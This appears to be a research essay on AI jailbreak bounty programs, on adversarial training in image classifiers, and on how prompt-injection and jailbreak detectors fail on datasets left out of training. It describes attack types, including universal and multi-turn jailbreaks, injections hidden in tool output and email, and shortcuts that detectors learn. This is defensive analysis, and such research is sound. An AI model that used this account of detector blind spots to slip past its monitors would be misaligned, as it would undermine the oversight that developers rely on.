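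Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection as excluded too. But according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Google pays when someone makes its AI take a harmful action or leak a user's data, and a prompt injection can do either. Someone who finds a prompt injection therefore earns nothing unless they can demonstrate one of these effects.

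| Program | Date of terms | How to report a jailbreak | Reward for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | July 2026 | By application, under an NDA | $50,000 if universal |
| OpenAI, general safety | March 2026 | Out of scope | None |
| Anthropic, biology | 2026 | By application, under an NDA | Up to $35,000 if novel and universal |
| Anthropic, cyber | August 2026 | Open to anyone, without an NDA | None |
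| Google | October 2025 | Feedback inside the product | None |
| SpaceXAI | August 2026 | By email | None |

Bounty terms change quickly. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed only Anthropic as having a bounty on universal jailbreaks. People who find attacks can also sell them to outside buyers. One buyer, 0DIN, runs a bounty that covers several companies' models. In its *Program Scope*, it offers $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

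### The finder's choice

Someone with a working attack can report it, publish it, sell it or keep it. Reporting is worth roughly

value of reporting = chance of payment × reward + credit − effort − risk

Someone who finds an attack can publish it for immediate attention, sell it for money, or keep it to themselves because a report would help the developer block it. Economists have studied the same choice for ordinary software. For instance, *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models when a company should offer a bounty and assumes that hackers might exploit a flaw for profit.

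Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak and thinks they have a 50% chance of being admitted to a program that offers $50,000, and then a 40% chance of being paid. The expected payment is $10,000. If adapting the attack to the developer's questions takes $3,000 of work, and the finder would pay $2,000 to avoid the NDA and the legal worry, reporting is worth $5,000. Posting the jailbreak online might be worth $1,000 in attention, so the finder reports it. Now suppose the jailbreak works on only some of the questions and would earn $2,000 at the developer's discretion. With the same chances, the expected payment is $400, which doesn't cover the work, so the finder posts the attack or forgets about it. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how a program's terms can lead finders to report universal jailbreaks but not partial ones.

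OpenAI's biology bounty asks for one reusable prompt that works on every question from a fresh chat. An attacker who builds up to a request over a long conversation, or rewrites the attack for each question, may get the same information without qualifying for the full reward. The 50% rule in the general safety bounty similarly excludes some prompt injections. A hidden instruction that hijacks one agent in ten fails the rule, but it would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read the page.

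When developers vet applicants, they select people with a record in security, biology or red-teaming. These people are more likely to recognise a dangerous answer, but they may also know the same literature and try the same methods. A self-taught researcher with an unusual approach and no affiliation is unlikely to be admitted, and has to complete the paperwork before knowing whether the attack is worth anything.

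When a bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), finders lose most of the credit for their attacks, so people who care about reputation or publication may not take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA "a lot to ask". The developer can also train on the attacks found through its bounty, while outside researchers build benchmarks without them. Public tests may therefore lack the attacks that people worked hardest on.

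If a bounty pays only the first of five equally quick finders, each finder's expected payment in the example falls from $10,000 to $2,000, and publishing becomes the better choice. The rule also weakens the incentive to report a second universal jailbreak, even one from a different family, unless the developer pays for it as a partial win. Anthropic avoids that problem by offering payment for each novel jailbreak, but this requires a definition of novelty. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives the difficulty of identifying duplicates as one reason Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounties, since Google pays only the first person to report a bug. A broad definition of a duplicate could lead a developer to treat a whole family of jailbreaks as one finding, while a narrow one could lead it to pay repeatedly for small changes to the same attack.

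**Developer grading.** Anthropic decides biology awards at its own discretion, using an internal rubric, so a finder can't predict the payment well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers have a reason to underrate submissions, because a successful universal jailbreak embarrasses the developer. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so they know the process well but aren't neutral about it. There is little public evidence on whether developers underrate submissions. The Effective Altruism Forum post found that OpenAI's general safety program had paid six rewards in total, and that the recent average was $250, the minimum. Its writer thought the systems were probably already fairly robust, but couldn't rule out strict grading or too few participants, because OpenAI doesn't publish the submissions it rejects.

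**Legal liability.** Testing for harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and a promise not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks if the developer has excluded them from its program. Piao and colleagues found such promises in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. Developers also worry about their own liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue for negligence. Some developers may therefore prefer not to receive detailed reports.

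### How a severity score could steer effort

Grading would be more predictable if developers shared a scale. Anthropic has drafted one for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are collaborating on it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, informational, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four things:

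- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If the answer is nowhere, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
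- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the sum into a provisional level. The assessor can then use judgement to raise that level, but not to lower it. For example, Anthropic says the assessor might raise it if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other open findings.

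These criteria are sensible for deciding what to fix first but would be awkward for deciding what to look for. A jailbreak that uses a new mechanism but has so far unlocked only something trivial gets CJS-0, although it could be the first sign of an attack family that a detector doesn't recognise. The discoverability score is also higher for techniques that anyone could find than for those that take a specialist months, though a capable attacker may well have that much time. Read literally, it even allows a finder to raise a jailbreak's score by publishing it. The cyber program pays nothing, so for now a high score can bring only attention and perhaps a faster fix. These effects would matter more if developers attached money to the levels.

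Severity counts would also be hard to compare over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The number of severe reports could therefore fall because publicly available tools had improved, even if the model was just as easy to jailbreak.

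### The case for narrow and confidential bounties

Developers have good reasons for most of these terms. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could contribute to mass deaths, while a trick that makes a chatbot swear harms almost nobody. A company that can review only so many reports should prioritize the first kind. Brown and Jaycox point out that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so payments for each one might never end. Requiring attacks to be reproducible also excludes lucky successes. Nguyen and colleagues found that even a plain harmful request can succeed if someone repeats it often enough, and a bounty on any single success would pay for such results.

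Vetting and secrecy are easiest to justify before a flaw is fixed. The question set reveals what the developer considers dangerous, and an attacker could use a working biology jailbreak the day it was posted. Open programs also take more work to run. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that public software bounties on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for companies, engage 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but receive at least ten times as many invalid reports.

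The argument for silence after a fix is weaker. A jailbreak that no longer works on one developer's model may still work on another's, so publishing it could expose the second model. But that is also a reason to tell the second developer, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the biology NDAs don't clearly allow participants to do. Google asks only for reasonable notice before publication, under the motto "we buy bugs, not silence". Since Google doesn't buy jailbreaks, we can't tell from its experience whether such a rule would be safe for the most serious biological jailbreaks.

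A narrow bounty can therefore be a good way to find the attacks a developer most needs to block, but its results are a poor sample of attacks in general. A detector trained on them will probably learn to recognize mainly reusable biology templates.

### Measured effects in ordinary software

So far, these effects on the sample are predictions based on the rules. Ordinary software bounties have existed for longer, and researchers have measured some of what happens in them.

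Individual researchers can noticeably change what a collection contains. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), by two people who each helped maintain a large public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a researcher who caused a large spike in one type of flaw in August 2008 by using a simple method to look for it. The flaw involved files that point to other files. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping them private to give his new business an advantage. Anyone using the databases to measure security would have seen the first type of flaw become more common and might later have seen the second become rarer, even though the software had hardly changed.

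They also found that one database may give ten related vulnerabilities a single entry while another gives them ten. They call this abstraction bias, and Google has the same difficulty with duplicate jailbreaks. Their evidence comes from cases they noticed in their work, so it shows that such distortions occur but not how large they usually are.

A small share of participants finds many of the bugs that earn bounties. *On Bounties and Boffins* (Trail of Bits, 2019) reproduces data from HackerOne and Facebook in which the 7% of participants with ten or more bugs earned 1,622 bounties, about 39% of the total. The other 93% earned 2,523. If jailbreak bounties are similarly concentrated, many of the reports developers receive will use the favourite methods of a few people.

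Reports also cluster early in a program's life. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public HackerOne programs and found that most discoveries came within weeks of launch. After that the rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the rate is about 40% of its one-week level after ten weeks and about 21% after a year.

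Maillart and colleagues explain this with a version of the finder's choice. Suppose each discovery multiplies the chance of another by β, which is less than 1, and the reward by Λ. Each discovery then multiplies the expected payoff by βΛ. With β = 0.8 and Λ = 1.1, the reward grows by 10% per bug, but the expected payoff shrinks by 12%, and after ten bugs it falls to 28% of its starting value. They found that in real programs the chance of another discovery fell faster than the reward rose, so a researcher does better to move to a new program, where the easy bugs have not yet been found.

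Studies disagree about whether researchers abandon old programs for new ones. Sridhar and Ng used a much larger dataset than the earlier analysis, with more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs between 2014 and 2020, and found no statistically significant effect of new programs on existing ones. They argue that the earlier analysis may have reversed cause and effect, since companies may open programs when existing ones are receiving many reports. But both studies found that reports decline as a program ages. Sridhar and Ng suggest that a company can offset this by adding new code for people to test, so a program's scope seems to affect how long reports keep coming.

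Sridhar and Ng estimate that a 10% higher bounty brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. If the same held for jailbreaks, OpenAI's increase from $25,000 to $50,000 would bring 7% to 15% more. That is a long extrapolation, because the estimate comes from software bounties with a median payment of $800. The estimate also ignores how severe the bugs were, and Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty programs. Still, it suggests that non-financial terms deserve at least as much attention as the size of the bounty.

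Sridhar and Ng say that hackers become much more active when a company starts publishing the vulnerabilities they found, which suggests that NDAs deter some people. They also cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, in which nearly 25% had withheld a vulnerability for fear of legal liability because the company had no disclosure policy. Both findings concern how many reports companies receive, and neither shows whether the withheld flaws differed from the reported ones.

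There is even less evidence for AI. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* found that security issues such as prompt injection made up 65% of the growth in valid AI reports in the year to June 2025, and safety issues such as misuse made up 35%. But a report is valid only if it satisfies a company's rules, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, so the split may reflect those rules as much as what people found.

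Nobody appears to have measured how an AI bounty's terms change the mix of attacks it attracts. Piao and colleagues, who read more of the policies than anyone else, leave the effect of policy design on reporting to future work. OpenAI may have useful data from before and after July 2026, when it stopped specifying the first success in its biology bounty. But it doubled the reward and made the program continuous at the same time, so the effects would be hard to separate even with access to every submission. The submissions from the earlier rounds are also under NDA.

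## Do image classifiers trained against one attack resist others?

Image classifiers are the easiest systems on which to test whether training against known attacks also protects against other kinds, because researchers can define an attack mathematically, train a classifier against it, and then attack the same classifier in a different way. In most of these experiments, the classifier loses much of its protection when the attack changes.

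### What adversarial training covers

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong those answers are. Adversarial training adds an attacker to the calculation:

minimise over θ: E[ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f(x′; θ), y) ]

θ is the parameters of the classifier f, x is a picture, y is its correct label, and E is the average over pictures. S(x) is the set of altered versions of the picture that the attacker may use. For each picture, the training program searches S(x) for the version with the highest loss, usually by making many small changes that raise the loss and pulling the result back into the set whenever it leaves. It then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that version.

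The researcher has to choose S(x), the set of altered images the attacker may use, in advance. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. A limit of 8/255, for example, lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to about 3% of the full range. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. A spatial attack warps the picture slightly by moving its pixels.

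These sets overlap only partly. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, the L-infinity limit, produces an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, which exceeds an L2 limit of 1. An attacker with that L2 limit could move a single value from its minimum to its maximum, about 32 times the L-infinity limit. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by half a pixel can exceed both limits.

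Even perfect adversarial training would guarantee nothing about pictures outside S(x), because the formula doesn't include them. In practice, training usually gives no firm guarantee inside the set either, because the search for the worst version is approximate.

### One classifier, several attacks

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with L-infinity, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each classifier still labelled correctly. The last column counts only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly under all four attacks.

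| Attacks used in training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 0.0 |
| All four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 21.4 |

L-infinity and L2 attacks both make small changes to colour values, and training on either gives some protection against the other. They are arguably variants within one attack family. Warping works differently, and training on it gives almost no protection against the other two, or vice versa. The classifier trained on L-infinity attacks labelled 4.8% of warped pictures correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing. A developer who knew only of L-infinity attacks would report 49.0% accuracy, but accuracy would fall to 1.0% if an attacker could choose any of the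 four attacks for each picture.

Training on all four attacks raises that last figure to 21.4%, but lowers accuracy against L-infinity attacks from 49.0% to 25.7% and against spatial attacks from 53.9% to 40.0%. Training also takes about four times as long, because the program runs every attack on every picture to find the most damaging one. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried averaging the loss over the four attacks. This kept L-infinity accuracy at 39.9%, but spatial accuracy dropped to 20.3% and accuracy against all four to 14.7%.

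### Attacks reserved for testing

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that developers agree not to train on. Two of them, a warping attack and an L1 attack (which limits the sum of all changes to a picture), already existed. The researchers designed the other four, which add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern, or alter the picture in the compressed form that JPEG files use. In each case, a program optimises the details, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to fool the classifier.

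For each attack, the score compares the classifier with others trained on that very attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies at six attack strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

A score of 50 thus means half the accuracy that dedicated training achieves. The benchmark averages this over the six attacks.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they raised the L-infinity limit used in training from 4/255 to 32/255, the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the six reserved attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone who tested only with L-infinity attacks would therefore have chosen the classifier that was weaker on average against the other six. L2 training did better, averaging up to 50.7, compared with 14.0 for ordinary training.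 Adding L-infinity attacks to it doubled the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark to eight main attacks, including overlaid wood-grain rings and coloured polygons, and reported plain average accuracy. A standard network scored 1.6% with ordinary training, 10.0% after L-infinity training and 13.9% after L2 training. The best model, DINOv2, was pretrained on a very large image collection and scored 27.7% without any adversarial training. Another large model scored 19.2% despite having 0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, the usual test. Size probably explains part of these higher scores, since a larger network with L-infinity training reached 25.8%.

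ImageNet-UA has its own selection effect, because the researchers chose attacks that a program can optimise quickly by following the classifier's gradients, which indicate how each small change affects the loss. Real attackers needn't limit themselves to such attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

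### A theory of unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out conditions under which training on a known set of changes S should also protect against an unforeseen set T, which they define as one that contains everything in S and more. For a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks, T might be all L-infinity changes plus all slight warps.

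They split the classifier into a part h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a part g, which turns the features into an answer. The variation of h across a set N is the average, over pictures, of the greatest distance between the features of two permitted versions of the same picture:

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses under the two sets, then

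L_T − L_S ≤ ρσV(h, T)

The constant σ limits how fast g's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The bound holds because S and T both include the unaltered picture, so moving from S to T can't add more loss than moving from the unaltered picture to its worst version in T. σ and ρ limit that increase in proportion to how far the features move.

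A developer who doesn't know T can't measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore also assume that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h the developer might end up with, where s is an expansion function that falls to zero as its input does. Suppose that ρσ = 1, that the variation on known attacks is 0.2, and that s triples its input. The unforeseen attack can add at most 0.6 to the loss. If the developer halves the variation on known attacks, the limit falls to 0.3, whatever the new attack is.

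The argument depends on whether such a function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for certain linear feature extractors and for attacks with limits like L-infinity and L2. For neural networks they have only measurements. They saved 315 versions of their networks during training for each of two known attacks, and in every comparison a straight line with a fairly gentle slope bounded the variation under the larger set. But those comparisons also involved only L-infinity and L2 changes. They also show that such a function may not exist if S contains only the unaltered picture, because the known variation is then always zero. An attack on features that no known attack disturbs would pose much the same problem, and a developer can't rule out such an attack before somebody reports it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can also be very loose.

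The theory did lead to a useful training method, which adds a penalty for variation on the known attack. In one network trained on L-infinity attacks, the method raised accuracy against a combination of L-infinity, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

### Broader defenses and their costs

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace the list of attacks with the set of all changes a person wouldn't notice. They approximated human perception by feeding two pictures to a neural network and measuring the distance between its internal activations. In a study with about 14,000 judgements, this distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed various attacks. They then trained classifiers on the worst changes within a fixed perceptual distance.

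On CIFAR-10, this perceptual training gave 21.9% accuracy against all four attacks in the table, slightly better than training on the four directly, and took a quarter of the time. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, accuracy against a set of five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. But accuracy against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 was 30.2%, compared with 49.0% for training specifically against them. The strongest perceptual attack reduced accuracy to 2.1%. The training does not cover visible alterations, such as a sticker on a sign.

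The attacks in that test may not count as unforeseen. Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual set already contains a large portion of them, so the classifier had in effect trained on a broader version of the test. The method still helped against the more varied attacks in ImageNet-UA, but by less. Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best classifier trained on a single type of limit.

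They also tested a method that learns which mixture of colour-value attacks to train on. They report 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, compared with 21.4% for the best single-attack training. However, another table in the paper gives 45.8% for single-attack training with the same type of network, and 51.5% when that training used a thousand times as many pictures, generated by computer. The advantage of training on several attacks may therefore be small.

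Purification cleans the picture before the classifier labels it. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), describes a program that adds random noise, blanks out random patches, and has a generative model redraw the picture. The researchers trained the generative model on simple adversarial examples and left the classifier unchanged. Using the settings of Laidlaw and colleagues, they measured 71.2% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, 73.4% against L2 attacks and 56.4% against spatial attacks, with 89.1% on unaltered pictures. Each figure is higher than the matching figures in the table above, except that ordinary training reaches 94.8% on unaltered pictures.

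Most of that gain seems to come from purification itself, because an earlier purifier without the extra training scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. Lin and colleagues tested on 512 pictures, which implies a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the two methods may be equally good. Purification also needs more computing. Its randomness makes the strongest attack harder to find, and although Lin and colleagues used attacks that average over the randomness, a better attack would lower the scores.

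### Results from 2025 and 2026

A classifier trained against small attacks can fail against larger ones of the same kind. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on L-infinity changes of 1/255. It labelled 86.8% of pictures correctly under attacks of that size but only 20.5% under attacks of 8/255, where a classifier trained at the larger size scored 43.1%. They then built a network that takes the expected attack size as an extra input, which scored 87.5% and 45.2% at the two sizes. On a harder dataset, a larger version of this network scored only 21.8% at the biggest attack size, compared with 39.6% for a dedicated classifier.

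Standard rankings still don't show how much less robust classifiers are to attacks they weren't trained against. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Their average accuracy across several kinds of perturbation limit was 12.3 percentage points below their L-infinity accuracy, and their worst result was 23.5 points below it. Models trained on L-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

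The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which covers 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, training method and dataset, all trained against L-infinity attacks. On two of the six datasets, the best combination stayed above 80% accuracy on unaltered pictures, under L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and under everyday damage such as blur. The researchers chose the best combinations using the results of these tests, which a developer facing an unknown attack couldn't do. But combinations that ranked high on one test mostly ranked high on the others, so choosing by the known attack would often have worked reasonably well.

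Good pretraining can thus help robustness transfer from one limit on colour values to another. These three studies provide much less evidence about deliberate warping or attacks from other families. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead updates the classifier as new attacks appear, because training on several attacks at once assumes the developer already knows them all.

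### From pictures to text

Text has no counterpart to the L-infinity limit, because the number of characters changed doesn't measure the change in meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a request, whereas a translation can preserve its meaning while changing nearly every character. A jailbreak also doesn't have to resemble any original text. In the image experiments, an attack succeeds if the label changes while the picture still shows the same thing, but for a jailbreak someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. The definitions of Dai and colleagues would allow a set of texts in place of a set of pictures, but a developer couldn't calculate the worst case without a list of all jailbreaks.

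Researchers can use the same experimental design for language models. They can test a defense on several attack families held out of training and report the worst result alongside the average. They can also check whether training harder against one family weakens the defense against the others, as it did in ImageNet-UA.

The percentages don't carry over to language models, which could resist unfamiliar attacks better or worse than image classifiers do. A language model may recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise because of what it learned in pretraining, much as DINOv2 withstood some attacks without any adversarial training. But someone writing a jailbreak has far more freedom than someone who can change each colour value in an image by at most 3%.

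## Do language-model defenses recognise attacks from unfamiliar sources?

In the image experiments, researchers changed the attack and kept the photographs the same. Attacks on language models come in datasets that differ in subject, layout and writing style, so testing a detector on a new dataset changes several things at once. Many published tests avoid this by taking the test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates the scores.

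### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Probes cost little to run because the model computes its activations anyway. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin took the 4,096 activations at the last token of the user's message, written h below, and trained a logistic regression on them:

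score = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

The prompts came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret such as a password. Fomin also counts undisguised harmful requests as attacks.

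Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts and splits them into five parts. It trains a detector on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The detector never sees its test prompts during training, but it sees others from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains the detector on every dataset except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats for each dataset. Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 rounds. Leave-one-dataset-out testing was already common in research on how classifiers cope with new kinds of data.

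The main result is an AUC, short for area under the curve. The curve plots the share of attacks a detector catches against its false positive rate, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

AUC = probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. The share of pairs in the wrong order thus rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B, where a point is 0.01 of AUC. (The rounded AUCs for the Qwen model, 0.998 and 0.829, imply 16.9.)

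Part of the drop may come from the calculation. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pools the scores from all the rounds. This compares attacks that one detector scored with harmless prompts that another scored, and the two may use the scale differently. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem. Six of the datasets have an official test portion, which allows a direct comparison on Llama-3.1-8B:

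| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's test portion has only 116 prompts, so its small drop could be noise. The large drops are far too large to be explained by noise.

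The results also depend heavily on the language model. InjecAgent is a dataset of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the detector caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. A developer could not have predicted either figure from the average over the other datasets alone.

### Learning the source instead of the attack

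Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. In these, any clue to where a prompt came from also gives away the right answer. Suppose a developer has four datasets of 1,000 prompts each:

- office emails, all harmless
- general-knowledge questions, all harmless
- role-play jailbreaks
- emails with hidden instructions, each laid out with a "Subject" label that the office emails lack

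A detector could learn to flag role-play and anything with the label, and to pass everything else. It would have 100% accuracy in cross-validation without having learned anything about hidden instructions. If the developer leaves out the emails with hidden instructions, every email in training is harmless, and the detector will probably miss all 1,000 attacks. If the developer leaves out the office emails instead, every email in training is an attack, and the detector may flag all 1,000 harmless ones.

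Some real datasets resemble Fomin's collection. The Enron emails are all harmless, while every prompt in LLMail, a set of prompt injections sent by email, has the labels "Subject" and "Body". Every Mosscap prompt includes the same instruction to guard a secret password. A detector trained on such data can learn to recognise the source instead of the attack. Arp and colleagues found this weakness in malware detectors, which had partly learned to recognise which app store an app came from.

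Fomin trained a classifier on activations to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. This shows that a detector could use the source, but not that it does, because the datasets also differ in subject and type of attack.

Fomin therefore looked at what the detectors rely on. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally corresponds to one concept. Fomin trained a detector on these features, then retrained it with each dataset missing in turn and calculated

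retention of a feature = smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

A feature whose weight falls from 10 to 3 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.3. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

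A shortcut in this sense may still be a real sign of an attack. Mosscap, which also supplies the password-extraction attacks, accounts for 6 of the 14 shortcuts on Llama. A feature that recognised such attacks would lose its weight if Mosscap were left out of training, because the remaining data would contain hardly any of them. Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

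Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, so single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation either. In these mixed datasets, a prompt's source alone doesn't determine whether it is an attack, but attacks and harmless prompts may still differ in ways peculiar to each dataset, such as length or style.

### Fixes that didn't close the gap

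Fomin tested how seven standard remedies changed the average accuracy on left-out datasets. Giving small datasets more weight lowered it by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula. Balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8 points, and balancing attacks against harmless prompts made almost no difference. Penalising the detector whenever a second classifier could identify the dataset raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, but the effect on individual datasets varied widely between runs. The largest gain was 0.7 points on Gemma, from deleting its 22 shortcuts.

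Fomin's remaining remedy was to find the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset and remove them before training the detector. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points on average, but it rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions instead had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify attacks, so a developer can't simply remove the dataset information and keep everything the detector needs. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, so a better version of one of them might still help.

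### When the harmless prompts change

The Enron dataset contains no attacks, so its result doesn't show whether the detector recognises unfamiliar ones. The detector's false positive rate on these emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when it had not trained on any of them. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, so the detector had already seen some of the prompts counted as new. This overlap probably makes the rise in false positives look smaller than it is.

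Other detectors have the same problem. Deepset's ready-made detector caught nearly every attack in Fomin's collection, but it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained detectors on one dataset at a time and tested them on others. When trained on one of these datasets, an ordinary classifier flagged 47% of harmless prompts on average. The paper's own method reduced this to 33%, but it missed 26% of attacks, compared with the classifier's 17%.

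A developer can always reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but the defense will then miss more attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) measured this trade-off for a probe on Llama-2. With the threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, the probe caught 95.4% of attacks, averaged over twelve jailbreak families, but it also flagged 19.8% of harmless messages from real users. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of real messages, it caught only 70.5% of the same attacks.

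The choice of harmless prompts can change which detector looks best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several types of detector on three public datasets and tested them on other sources. Large neural networks did best overall, but a simple model based on word frequencies stayed competitive in a test where the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks.

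### A new dataset or a new family?

A detector tested on a left-out dataset may still have trained on the same family of attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of plain harmful requests, and when Fomin left one out, the other stayed in the training data. The Llama detector still caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, compared with 90.8% of AdvBench. For most datasets, this method tests detection of new instances and variants of known families from a new source.

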